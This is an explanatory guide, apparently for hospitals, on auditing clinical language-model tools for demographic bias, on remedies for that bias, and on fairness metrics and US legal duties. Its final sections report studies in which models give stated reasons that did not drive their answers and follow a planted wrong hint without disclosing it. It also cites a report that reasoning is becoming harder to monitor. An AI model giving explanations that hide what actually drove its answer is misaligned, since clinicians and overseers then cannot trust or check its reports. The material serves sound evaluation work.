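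Training data alone doesn't show what a particular model will do. Soetan tested ClinicalBERT, a small 2019 model trained on the Boston notes, by hiding words in real sentences and measuring the probabilities the model gave to possible words. "Requesting" was almost twice as common in the notes of Black patients as in those of White patients, yet the model gave "requested" a lower probability for Black patients than for White men. Of 32 significant differences, 21 went in the opposite direction from the notes, but the paper elsewhere gives the number of significant findings as 17, so the exact share is doubtful.

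### How to run a counterfactual audit

Suppose the American hospital wants to know whether its chest-pain tool treats women as less urgent than men. The audit has six steps.

1. Choose cases that leave room for judgement. The hospital collects or writes several hundred realistic notes and leaves out those with an obvious answer. If a note includes a heart tracing that proves a heart attack, the tool will probably give the same answer for every patient. Young and Matthews met a similar problem in a pilot. When a case stated the patient's own pain score, four models copied the number in 61% to 100% of their answers, so the pilot could not reveal any bias in how they assessed pain.

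2. Change one trait and nothing else. The hospital copies each note and alters only the patient's sex, including the pronouns. To test ethnicity, it can state the group or imply it with a name, and it needs several names for each group. In Young and Matthews' audit, Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly above that of White men. Most of the gap came from one name. The other patients scored 0.13 points higher than "Greg Baker" on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 0.01 points higher than "Todd Walsh".

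3. Run every version several times, because the same note can produce different answers. The share of answers that change when nothing in the prompt has changed is called the noise floor. In research that Young and Matthews cite, it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. The hospital should use the prompt, model version and settings that it plans to use in the emergency department.

4. Test the direction of the changes. For each pair, the hospital records whether the woman's answer was more urgent, less urgent or the same. It then checks whether the changes lean one way more than chance would explain.

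5. Correct for the number of comparisons. An audit of sex, age, ethnicity, income and language involves many tests, and some will look significant by luck.

6. Report what the audit could have missed. A result of "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few cases. The hospital should decide beforehand how large a difference would be harmless, and then check whether the whole range of uncertainty around its result falls within that limit.

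In the fourth step, each case should count once, however many times the hospital ran it. Running one note 100 times measures the model's response to that note more precisely but adds no patients. For example, Young and Matthews had only six test cases of their own. If identity made no difference, each case would be equally likely to lean either way, giving 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. Even if all six cases leaned the same way, the two-sided p-value would be 2/64, or 0.031, which would not be significant after correction for seven comparisons. They therefore relied on 50 further cases that a clinician had written.

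### Why the number of changed answers misleads

The hospital runs 500 notes, each in a male and a female version, and takes the tool's most common answer for each version. The invented results are:

| | Female version: urgent | Female version: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Male version: urgent | 150 | 40 |
| Male version: not urgent | 20 | 290 |

The answer differs in 60 pairs, or 12%. In 40 of them the woman's answer was less urgent, and in 20 the man's was. The 440 pairs with matching answers contain no information about direction, so McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores them. If sex made no difference, the 60 changes should split about evenly, like 60 tosses of a coin. The test compares the two counts:

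(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 = 6.67

A value this large or larger would occur by chance about once in 100 audits (p ≈ 0.01). The tool gave a less urgent answer to 20 more women than men, an effect size of 4% of the 500 cases.

Tools with very different biases could all change 60 answers, so the raw count does not measure bias. A second tool might change 100 answers, 50 in each direction, which would make it erratic but give it a McNemar statistic of zero. A third might change only 30 answers, 27 of them to the disadvantage of women. Its statistic would be 19.2, strong evidence of bias, yet it would look the least biased of the three if judged only by the number of changed answers.

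The noise floor shows how much of the raw count could be due to chance. If the hospital ran the female version twice and 55 of the 500 answers differed, chance alone could explain most of the 60 changes. Random variation pushes answers both ways about equally, so it does not produce a 40–20 split, but it can make a real skew harder to detect. Published audits often report only the share of changed answers. Young and Matthews mention an earlier audit of theirs in which swapping the patient's sex changed 9.9% to 43.8% of triage answers in five commercial models. The lower end of that range is within the noise that others have measured.

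A direction test can also miss bias when opposite errors cancel out across the whole set of cases, for example if the tool underrates chest pain in women but overrates their headaches. The hospital can look for this by testing each complaint separately, or by running each version of a case many times and comparing the two sets of answers.

Extra tests make correction more important. If the hospital compares seven groups with White men and no group really differs, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, if the tests are independent. Holm's method, which Young and Matthews used, compares the smallest of the seven p-values with 0.05/7, or 0.0071, the next smallest with 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. The p-value of 0.0098 from the example would fail at the first step. The hospital should then test that comparison again on new cases rather than conclude that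 the tool is fair, because a correction lowers the risk of false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss.

### What recent audits have found

A 2025 review by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found gender bias in 93.7% of the studies that looked for it and racial or ethnic bias in 90.9%. A study can count towards these percentages however small the difference it found, so they are weak evidence of how biased a typical model is. The designs and sizes of individual audits are more informative.

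The largest of the audits below began as *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), which collected 432,000 answers on 500 cases. The *Nature Medicine* paper that followed a year later covered 1,000 emergency cases and 1.7 million outputs, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution. TechTarget reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that each appeared with 31 different identities and once with none. Across nine models, those 32 versions of each case make 288,000 combinations, with about six outputs for each.

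| Audit | Models | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Nine (in the 2024 version, eight open-source and one proprietary) | 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions; 1.7 million outputs |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k, Baichuan2-turbo | 19 cases in 32 versions, 25 runs each; 45,600 answers |
| Tsintsiper and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-chat | 50 cases in male and female versions, ten runs at each of three randomness settings |
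| McCalla and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat, DeepSeek-reasoner, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,152 short case descriptions, one run each; 11,520 answers |
| Young and Matthews | 17, including GPT-4.1 mini, gpt-oss 120B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3 235B | 56 pain cases with eight identities, stated or implied by a name; 58,080 answers |

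Several of these audits found that models recommended different next steps for patients in difficult social circumstances. According to Wang and colleagues, models in Omar and colleagues' audit recommended urgent care or invasive treatment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often than clinical reasoning supported. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that referrals for mental-health assessment also varied with the patient's identity, and recommendations for advanced imaging varied with income. More treatment is not necessarily an advantage, since an unnecessary invasive test exposes the patient to risk without benefit.

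The direction of these effects varies between studies, even when the research teams overlap. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 bowel and stomach cases, asking each question once per version. The odds that models recommended a mental-health assessment were about one and a half times as high for homeless, low-income and some transgender patients as for patients with no stated identity. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) repeated each question ten times and collected about two million answers. In that study, the models recommended fewer mental-health assessments for similar groups. A hospital therefore cannot infer the direction of bias in its chest-pain tool from an audit of another complaint.

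A model can also pick up bias from the health system its training text describes. The three Chinese models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, and the gap was significant in 16 of 19 cases. Qwen-turbo accounted for most of the gap. Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as a form of refusal, since Chinese hospitals risk not being paid by uninsured patients. They found no significant differences in recommendations for advanced imaging by income or any other factor.

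The two hospitals want ranked lists, and the evidence on them is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' study, changing a patient's demographic details shifted the rank of the experts' preferred diagnosis in 11 of 19 cases. Each comparison within a case compared 1,200 answers with 1,200 others, so even small shifts were statistically significant, and no group did consistently worse. In an emergency case whose most likely cause was acid reflux, the models ranked reflux higher for women (average rank 3.2, against 4.0 for men) and pulmonary embolism higher for men (5.7, against 6.4 for women). Such shifts can matter in a tool that shows only five diagnoses, because a small change in rank can remove a dangerous condition from the screen.

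Tsintsiper and colleagues reported that the male and female lists contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of comparisons, but one different diagnosis out of five was enough to count. Their overlap score divides the number of shared diagnoses by the number that appear on either list, so two lists of five that share four diagnoses score 4/6, or 0.67. The models averaged between 0.66 and 0.78 at the middle randomness setting, so the typical pair shared about four of five diagnoses. The researchers did not compare two sets of runs on the same version to measure how much the lists differ by chance. Randomness probably explains some of the difference, since GPT-4o mini's overlap fell from 0.76 to 0.50 as they turned up the randomness setting.

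The largest effects appeared when the clinical picture was unclear. McCalla and colleagues described patients who either plainly had anorexia nervosa or had weight loss that could also fit depression. The ten models diagnosed anorexia in almost all the plain cases, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients, 71% of Latin American patients and 24.8% of White patients. Random variation cannot explain gaps this wide, because 97.5% of answers stayed the same when 192 of the descriptions were rerun at a slightly different randomness setting.

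The study's summary says that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" to receive a diagnosis of depression, but 6.09 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio exaggerates differences between common events. The rates themselves, 62% and 24.8%, differ by a factor of 2.5. The 576 ambiguous descriptions combine 192 patient profiles with only three writing styles, so they cover a narrow range of illness. Ten models from five developers gave 720 answers for White women, and none was depression. Such uniformity is surprising for an effect of identity alone. Someone should reproduce it from the published texts before relying on the size of the effects.

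Young and Matthews, by contrast, found almost no differences between patient groups. Of 1,386 comparisons between a patient group and White men, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Up to about 69 would be expected on average even if identity had no effect. Every difference in pain severity was within one point on the ten-point scale, and the largest on the 50 clinician-written cases was 0.17. Six differences remained significant after correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because for nine of 238 differences in how often models offered one, the study could not rule out a gap of more than ten percentage points. The expert's answer in all 50 cases was to offer a low dose, so the audit could not test whether models wrongly give opioids to some groups.

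Young and Matthews suggest that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant has removed the most direct forms of racial bias, at least for short questions with short answers. The eating-disorder results count against the idea that short answers explain the lack of bias, since all ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, gave short answers and still diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White ones. The difficulty of the case may matter more. In the pain audit, the clinical facts determined at least 79% of the variation in each model's severity ratings on the clinician-written cases, leaving little for identity to influence. Tessler and colleagues also found smaller effects in clearer cases. An emergency note written at triage, before any test results, is closer to an ambiguous case than a clear one.

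In the pain audit, the choice of model affected the recommended opioid dose more than the patient's identity did. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, running on different software and at different numerical precision, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they chose the high dose. An audit of one version or set-up therefore can't be relied on for another.

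### When a difference is sound medicine

Some diagnoses should change with patient characteristics such as age or pregnancy. Pulmonary embolism is more likely in pregnancy, and a model that ignored age when judging chest pain would be dangerous. An auditor who treated every changed answer as bias would make the tool's diagnoses worse.

A difference in diagnosis is justified if the trait changes the probability of the disease given everything else in the note. It isn't enough for the disease to be more common among people with the trait. For example, sickle-cell disease is more common among people of African descent, but once the note contains a blood test for it, the patient's ethnicity adds no information.

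Wang and colleagues asked seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, which of two ten-year-olds, one from a poor household and one from a rich one, was more likely to become obese if all other conditions were equal. The models chose the poor child in 40 of 42 decisions. Childhood obesity is more common among poor children in many countries, largely because of diet and surroundings, but the question ruled out such differences. The models were repeating a true statistic that did not answer the question. When comparing urban and rural children, Western models tended to choose the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, although all the questions were in English. Both patterns may be accurate in some places. A Belgian hospital that runs a Chinese model, as Saint-Luc does, should check that it does not apply Chinese patterns of disease to patients in Brussels.

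Published rates can themselves be biased. Doctors tend to recognise heart disease later in women, as Tsintsiper and colleagues note, so records may understate how often women have it. A model that ranks heart attack lower for women because of those records repeats the doctors' error, and the data appear to support it. Better evidence comes from studies that gave every patient the same tests, whatever the doctor suspected.

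Even an accurate difference in probability may not justify a difference in care. Suppose that, given everything in the note, the chance of a heart attack is 10% for a man and 6% for a woman. If the hospital repeats the troponin test whenever the chance exceeds 2%, both patients need it. A tool that reports both probabilities is accurate, but one that lists heart attack as a possible diagnosis only for the man could lead clinicians to skip a test the woman needs.

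Known disease patterns do not explain every result. In the eating-disorder audit, models diagnosed anorexia in 29.8% of male patients and 17.5% of female patients, although doctors diagnose it far more often in women. Such findings are easier to judge if the hospital's doctors write down, before the audit, which diagnoses should vary with each trait, in which direction and on what evidence. Any other significant change in diagnosis then needs an explanation.

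### Whether test cases predict harm to patients

The audit shows that two answers differ, but not which one is wrong or whether a patient would be harmed, since a doctor might ignore both. The written cases are also simpler than real notes, few of which begin with "a 38-year-old Black woman". Ethnicity and poverty usually have to be inferred from a name, an address, the type of insurance or a remark about an interpreter, often in a long record full of other details. The form of the question also affects the results. Young and Matthews cite an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while switching from rating applications to ranking them changed the results about as much as the demographic details did.

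Audits built on real patients have had mixed results. In a separate study of pain, researchers rewrote 40 real cases from MIMIC-IV for every combination of ethnicity and sex and found no effect on the pain ratings or opioid recommendations of GPT-4 and Gemini. In emergency triage, however, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps between combinations of sex and race.

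A more direct test compares changes in the model's answers with what happened to the patients. Jarrett and colleagues did this for emergency triage in a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, which Young and Matthews summarise. Adding a psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use or frequent visits to a case, or changing the patient's age, led to harmful changes in the priority models gave it, but adding race, language or insurance status did not. The result on race agrees with the pain audit, and the findings suggest that a hospital testing only sex and ethnicity could miss the more dangerous errors.

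One plausible reason is that developers train models to be careful with race, while a psychiatric history is a medical fact that a model is supposed to use. Anxiety can cause chest pain, so a history of anxiety may reasonably lead a model to rank it higher as a diagnosis. The history does harm when it also leads the model to rank an aortic dissection lower. Counting changed answers cannot distinguish reasonable changes from harmful ones, but comparing the answers with the patients' later diagnoses can.

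The two hospitals could apply this method to past emergency notes. They would add or remove a history of depression, a homeless shelter as the address or a mention of cocaine use, and record how far each time-critical diagnosis moved on the list. They would then check the patients who had a time-critical condition, because a drop in rank matters most for them. Unequal care can also distort the recorded outcomes, since a heart attack that nobody looked for may never enter the record. Deaths in the following month are harder to miss than a diagnosis, so the hospitals should count them as well, including deaths at home.

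## Reducing bias and checking what the remedy costs

A hospital whose audit finds bias has to reduce it without making the tool less accurate. Every remedy changes some of the model's answers, including some that were right, so the hospital should repeat both its accuracy test and its bias audit after each attempt.

### Leaving out traits the task does not need

The simplest remedy is to delete a trait from the note before the model receives it. A chest-pain tool does not need a patient's religion or type of insurance, and often does not need their ethnicity.

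Deleting mentions of a patient's race from medical notes may not stop a model from inferring it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied two small versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 on discharge summaries from the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned the patient's race, but a single pattern of activity inside the larger model separated Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. The pattern responded to "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds.

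A model may also guess at missing information. The models that Tsintsiper and colleagues tested assumed that every cardiology patient was male. If a model makes the same assumption without stating it while ranking causes of chest pain, deleting "female" from the note could harm women.

Some patient traits affect diagnosis. The upper limit of normal for troponin differs by sex, and on one widely used test it is about 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. A result of 25 suggests heart damage in a woman but is normal in a man, so a tool without the patient's sex cannot interpret it. If the laboratory has marked the 25 as high, the mark reveals that the patient is a woman. Ancestry can also matter. In a young adult with chest pain and no recorded blood test for sickle-cell disease, African descent makes acute chest syndrome, a dangerous lung complication of that disease, more likely.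 The chest-pain tool should therefore keep age and sex, and the hospital's doctors should decide whether to include ancestry.

### Instructing the model

A hospital can instead keep the note intact and tell the model to ignore a trait. Ahsan and Wallace added the sentence "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" to five tests, including whether a note showed signs of cocaine abuse and whether a patient should get pain relief. The instruction narrowed the gap between Black and White patients in four tests. In the cocaine test it overcorrected, and the model leaned towards "yes" for White patients.

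Instructions meant to reduce bias can also make a model less accurate. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, describing the patient as male in one run and female in the other. The answer changed in 25.1% of cases. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings corrected 12.9% of its wrong answers but made 2.8% of its correct answers wrong. Because roughly six in seven answers had been right to begin with, this was a net loss of 126 correct answers. Asking for a neutral, objective evaluation led to a net loss of 83. Asking the model to reason step by step turned 47.5% of the correct answers into wrong ones, although some of these may only have been in a format that the scoring did not accept.

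The most detailed test of prompts on current commercial models comes from radiology. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) used 286 puzzle cases from the journal *Radiology*. They wrote each case in eight versions, combining four ethnic groups with two sexes, and left out diseases that mainly affect one sex. Under each of three prompts, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version three times from a written description of the scans and three times from the images, giving 123,552 answers in total. From the written descriptions, GPT-5 was right in about 81% of cases and the other two in about 55%. From the images, GPT-5 was right in about half and the others in about a quarter.

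| Prompt | Significant differences, out of 96 comparisons | Largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups of the same sex |
|---|---|---|
| Give the most probable diagnosis | 10 | 3.5 percentage points |
| Repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results | 4 | 2.7 points |
| Think step by step | 0 | 2.5 points |

Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased and that step-by-step prompting may help, but the evidence for both conclusions is weak. The team did not correct for the number of comparisons, and 14 significant results out of 288 is about what chance alone would produce at the 5% level. Zero significant results out of 96 would be unusual if the comparisons were independent, but they overlap because each group's accuracy enters several of them. The largest gap shrank only from 3.5 points to 2.5, and the team did not test whether the prompts differed in how much bias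 they left. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts, so step-by-step prompting at least did these models little harm. The Llama 3.1 8B result suggests that the same may not hold for a small open-weight model.

### Letting the tool abstain, and giving it guidelines

The hospital can let the tool answer that the note contains too little information for a ranked list. In Tsintsiper and colleagues' test, the option to decline stopped most of the guesses about sex, but the researchers did not try it on diagnoses.

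Abstention can replace a gap in accuracy between groups with a less visible gap in how often the tool gives an answer. Suppose the chest-pain tool withholds its list for 5% of patients under 65 and 25% of patients over 80, whose notes more often describe confusion or several illnesses at once. The lists it does show might be equally accurate for both groups, but a quarter of patients over 80 would get no help from it. The hospital should report how often the tool abstains in each group, next to its accuracy.

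Retrieval can supply the model with current guidelines to counter outdated claims about race in its training text. If the prompt contains the current kidney function formula, the model is less likely to use the old race-adjusted one. Retrieval will not help when the guideline is biased or the software finds the wrong passage. It also seems unlikely to correct a bias that no guideline addresses, such as ranking anxiety higher as a diagnosis for women than for men. A hospital that adds guidelines to its prompts should run its bias audit with and without them.

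### Fine-tuning on balanced or corrected cases

Developers can reduce bias through fine-tuning by adding cases from groups underrepresented in the original training text, correcting diagnoses that later proved wrong, or training on male and female versions of each case with the same answer. The last method teaches the model to disregard sex in those cases.

Training on ordinary records is not enough to remove bias. The EarlyDx team's fine-tuned model was still less accurate for older patients. Correcting the records takes doctors' time, because they have to find misdiagnoses such as a woman's heart attack recorded as anxiety. Training on paired versions of a case that differ only in the patient's sex can also teach the model to ignore sex where it matters, so the developer should leave out cases where the diagnosis depends on a troponin result.

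Balancing the data also makes the model more likely to leak patient details, because paired versions of a record and repeated cases from a small group both put the same patient's details into training more than once. If the hospital has only 60 patients over 90 with an aortic dissection and repeats each record ten times, it raises the risk for patients who are already among the easiest to identify. To balance the data, the hospital also has to know each patient's group, and in the EU it needs a legal basis for using ethnicity this way.

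### Altering the model's internal features

A hospital that runs an open-weight model can also change the model's internal computation. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a simpler network, to break the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which a person can label. The pattern linked to Black patients in Gemma 2 was one such feature.

Ahsan and Wallace showed that this feature affects the model's answers. When they artificially strengthened it, the share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. When they strengthened it for White patients, the share fell by 1 point in the smaller model and rose by 9 in the larger.

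Switching the feature off worked well on a simple task. Of the patients with cocaine abuse that the smaller model invented, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes cut this to 64%, and removing the feature cut it to 46%. On the five more realistic tests, however, removing every race-related feature the researchers had found barely changed the answers. The racial gap narrowed slightly in two tests and stayed the same in three. The researchers suggest that in real notes the model's representation of race may be spread out and mixed with clinical information, so that removing one would damage the other. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated mortgage decisions, where information about race affected the outcome but a sparse autoencoder did not isolate it.

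Sakib and colleagues used a different method, which does not require knowing which trait causes the errors. It measures whether each layer of the model favours "yes" or "no". If the early and late layers agree and the preference grows stronger, the method reinforces it. If an early "yes" does not strengthen, the method pushes against it. Otherwise, it usually leaves the answer alone. On the 16 diseases, the method corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong, a net gain of 201 correct answers. The share of answers that changed with the patient's stated sex fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension but rose for two diseases.

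Most of the bias therefore remained. The team tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the method works only on questions with a fixed set of answers. The chest-pain tool could use the method for a question such as "Does this note suggest aortic dissection?", but not to write a ranked list.

### What "fair" can mean

If the tool's results still differ between men and women after the hospital has tried these remedies, whether the difference is unfair depends on which measure should be equal for both. That could be sensitivity (the share of ill patients the tool flags), predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are ill), or calibration (how closely the stated probabilities match actual rates of illness).

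In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 men and 40 of 1,000 women with chest pain have a time-critical cause. The tool gives each patient either a 42% or a 2% probability of having such a cause, and flags those with 42%.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a time-critical cause | 100 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| Given 42% and flagged | 200, of whom 84 are ill | 50, of whom 21 are ill |
| Given 2% and cleared | 800, of whom 16 are ill | 950, of whom 19 are ill |
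| Calibration | Exact | Exact |
| Positive predictive value | 42% | 42% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 52.5% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated for both sexes and its flags are equally reliable, but it misses almost half of the ill women. To match its sensitivity for men, it would have to flag 13 more ill women. It rated those 13 at 2% and cannot distinguish them from the other women with that rating, so it would have to flag about 650 more women to find them. Only 34 of the 700 women then flagged would be ill, and the predictive value for women would fall to 4.9%. If the tool also printed "42%" beside all 700, it would be badly calibrated.

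The cause is arithmetic. If p is the share of patients who are ill, s the sensitivity and f the share of healthy patients whom the tool flags by mistake, then

positive predictive value = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

For men, f is 116 of 900, or 12.9%. For women, whose p is 4%, f would have to be 4.8% to give the same sensitivity and predictive value as for men. The tool would therefore need to separate ill from healthy patients much better among women than among men. All three kinds of equality can hold if the disease is equally common in both groups or the tool makes no errors. Otherwise, they can hold together only by an unusual coincidence.

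Some people define fairness as demographic parity, which means the tool flags the same share of each group. Ahsan and Wallace warn that this can make a model ignore clinical facts associated with race. In the example, the tool would have to flag the same share of women as men, although men are two and a half times as likely to be ill.

For chest pain, missing an aortic dissection is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so the hospital has good reason to put sensitivity first and accept more false alarms among women. But flagging 700 of 1,000 women would overwhelm the department. Adding information that separates the 2% group, such as a repeat troponin result, would be better than moving the threshold.

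### The American duty to act

American hospitals also have a legal duty to look for bias and reduce it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. In May 2024, HHS issued a rule applying it to "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210). The definition covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including the chest-pain tool.

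The federal rule *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) prohibits a hospital from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through such a tool. The hospital must also make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these traits, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These two duties took effect on 1 May 2025, and both apply to the chest-pain tool because its inputs include the patient's age and sex.

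The rule does not define reasonable efforts. The main guidance is a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (10 January 2025). The office said it would judge each case separately and consider the hospital's size and resources, what was known about the tool's risks at the time, whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer would have to do more than a small clinic.

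A hospital can identify risks of bias by asking vendors which patient traits their tools use, searching the medical literature, and running counterfactual audits, which test whether changing a trait changes the output. It can reduce those risks by writing policies, training staff to override the tool and report problems, monitoring results in real use, and telling patients about risky tools. The HHS Office for Civil Rights said that using race as an input may attract more scrutiny than using age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose.

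The rule still appears to be in force, though HHS now enforces civil rights law more narrowly. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rest, and the section on decision support tools was still in the federal code on 16 July. A week later, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. A hospital no longer breaks HHS's Title VI rules just because a neutral practice has unequal effects, but HHS will still consider statistical gaps as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

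HHS did not mention decision support tools when it announced that change. The duties to identify and reduce risk do not depend on intent, so a hospital should assume they still apply. It is less clear whether HHS would act against an unintended racial gap in a tool's accuracy. HHS also said it would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". A hospital that set a lower threshold for one ethnic group to equalise sensitivity might therefore face a complaint of intentional discrimination, so it should take legal advice first.

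## Judging whether the model's stated reasons can be relied on

A bias audit measures how often a tool is wrong across many patients, but a doctor in the emergency department has to decide about one. The tool's explanation can help by giving the doctor something to check. If the tool ranks pulmonary embolism first and cites a swollen calf and a long flight, the doctor can examine the calf and ask about the flight. This check is useful whether or not those findings affected the ranking. But the explanation shows how the model reached its ranking only if it is faithful, meaning that the calf and the flight did move pulmonary embolism up the list.

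### Why a written reason may not be the real one

A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting one token after another. If the diagnosis comes first, the model predicts the explanation from text that already contains the diagnosis, and the most likely explanation is what a doctor would normally write to support it. No step in this process examines the computation that produced the diagnosis.

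Most current models write some working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. But the diagnosis may already be fixed once the model has processed the note, and the working then leads to it without affecting it. Some developers hide the working and show users only a summary, which is itself generated text. In early December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

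In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with features of the prompt that the models' explanations never mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models also justify answers after the fact on ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between commercial models, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues more generally that a model's written reasoning does not amount to an explanation of its answer. Critics raise two objections that also matter for the medical results. They argue that reasoning can be faithful without naming every influence on it, and that the result depends on how researchers measure faithfulness.

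### Removing a finding that the model cited

The simplest test is to ask the model for a diagnosis and the findings behind it, delete one of those findings from the note and run the model again. If the model cited a swollen calf and still ranks pulmonary embolism first without it, that finding was not decisive.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six models and 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the score for a question was

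score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

The average was 0.233, so fewer than one in four cited concepts affected the answer. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart vessel. GPT-4o mini kept its answer when the researchers removed the facial abnormalities, which it had cited, but changed it when they removed the heart abnormality.

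Stronger models scored lower still. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 such questions and asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

These figures do not mean that 77% or 90% of the reasons were false. A patient with crushing chest pain, a raised troponin and a heart tracing typical of a heart attack is still having a heart attack if the note omits one of the three, so even a perfectly faithful model would keep its answer. This may also explain why correct answers scored lower (0.21) than wrong ones (0.40), a result that worries Bolla and colleagues. They suspect shortcuts, but easy questions may contain more evidence than a model needs.

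Chance can push the score the other way. OpenBioLLM 8B, a small medical model, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs on unaltered questions, so much of its score of 0.28 could be noise. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than they turned right answers wrong. That would be strong evidence against the stated reasons, but the first rate covers only questions the model had initially got wrong, and GPT-5 had got just eight wrong. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points after the removals.

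The two hospitals can run a better version on their own tool by adding comparisons. In an invented example, the first diagnosis on the list changes in 24% of runs after the hospital deletes a cited finding, in 10% after it deletes an uncited finding, and in 9% when it reruns the note unchanged. The cited findings clearly matter more than the others. If the first two figures were equal, the hospitals could learn nothing from the explanations about what drives the list. When a patient has more evidence than the diagnosis needs, deleting one finding may not change the list even if the tool relied on it, so the hospitals can also delete all the cited findings at once.

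### Planting a misleading cue

A tester can also add something to the prompt that should not decide the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to the same 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Fall in accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
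|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 65 points | 74% | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 69 points | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 74 points | 85% | Almost none |

Claude disclosed the hint about half the time but followed it as readily as the other models did. The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a line stating the correct answer resembles an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the worked examples in the prompt always had B as the right answer, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

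Emergency notes contain many cues between these extremes. A referral letter may say "probable reflux", or an ambulance crew may write "anxiety?". The hospital can add such a line to the notes of past patients who turned out to have an aortic dissection, record how far dissection drops on the list, and read the explanation. An earlier doctor's opinion is legitimate evidence, so a small drop may be reasonable. A large drop is worrying if the explanation gives another reason for it, because the doctor reading it would not know to discount the letter.

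### Altering or removing the reasoning

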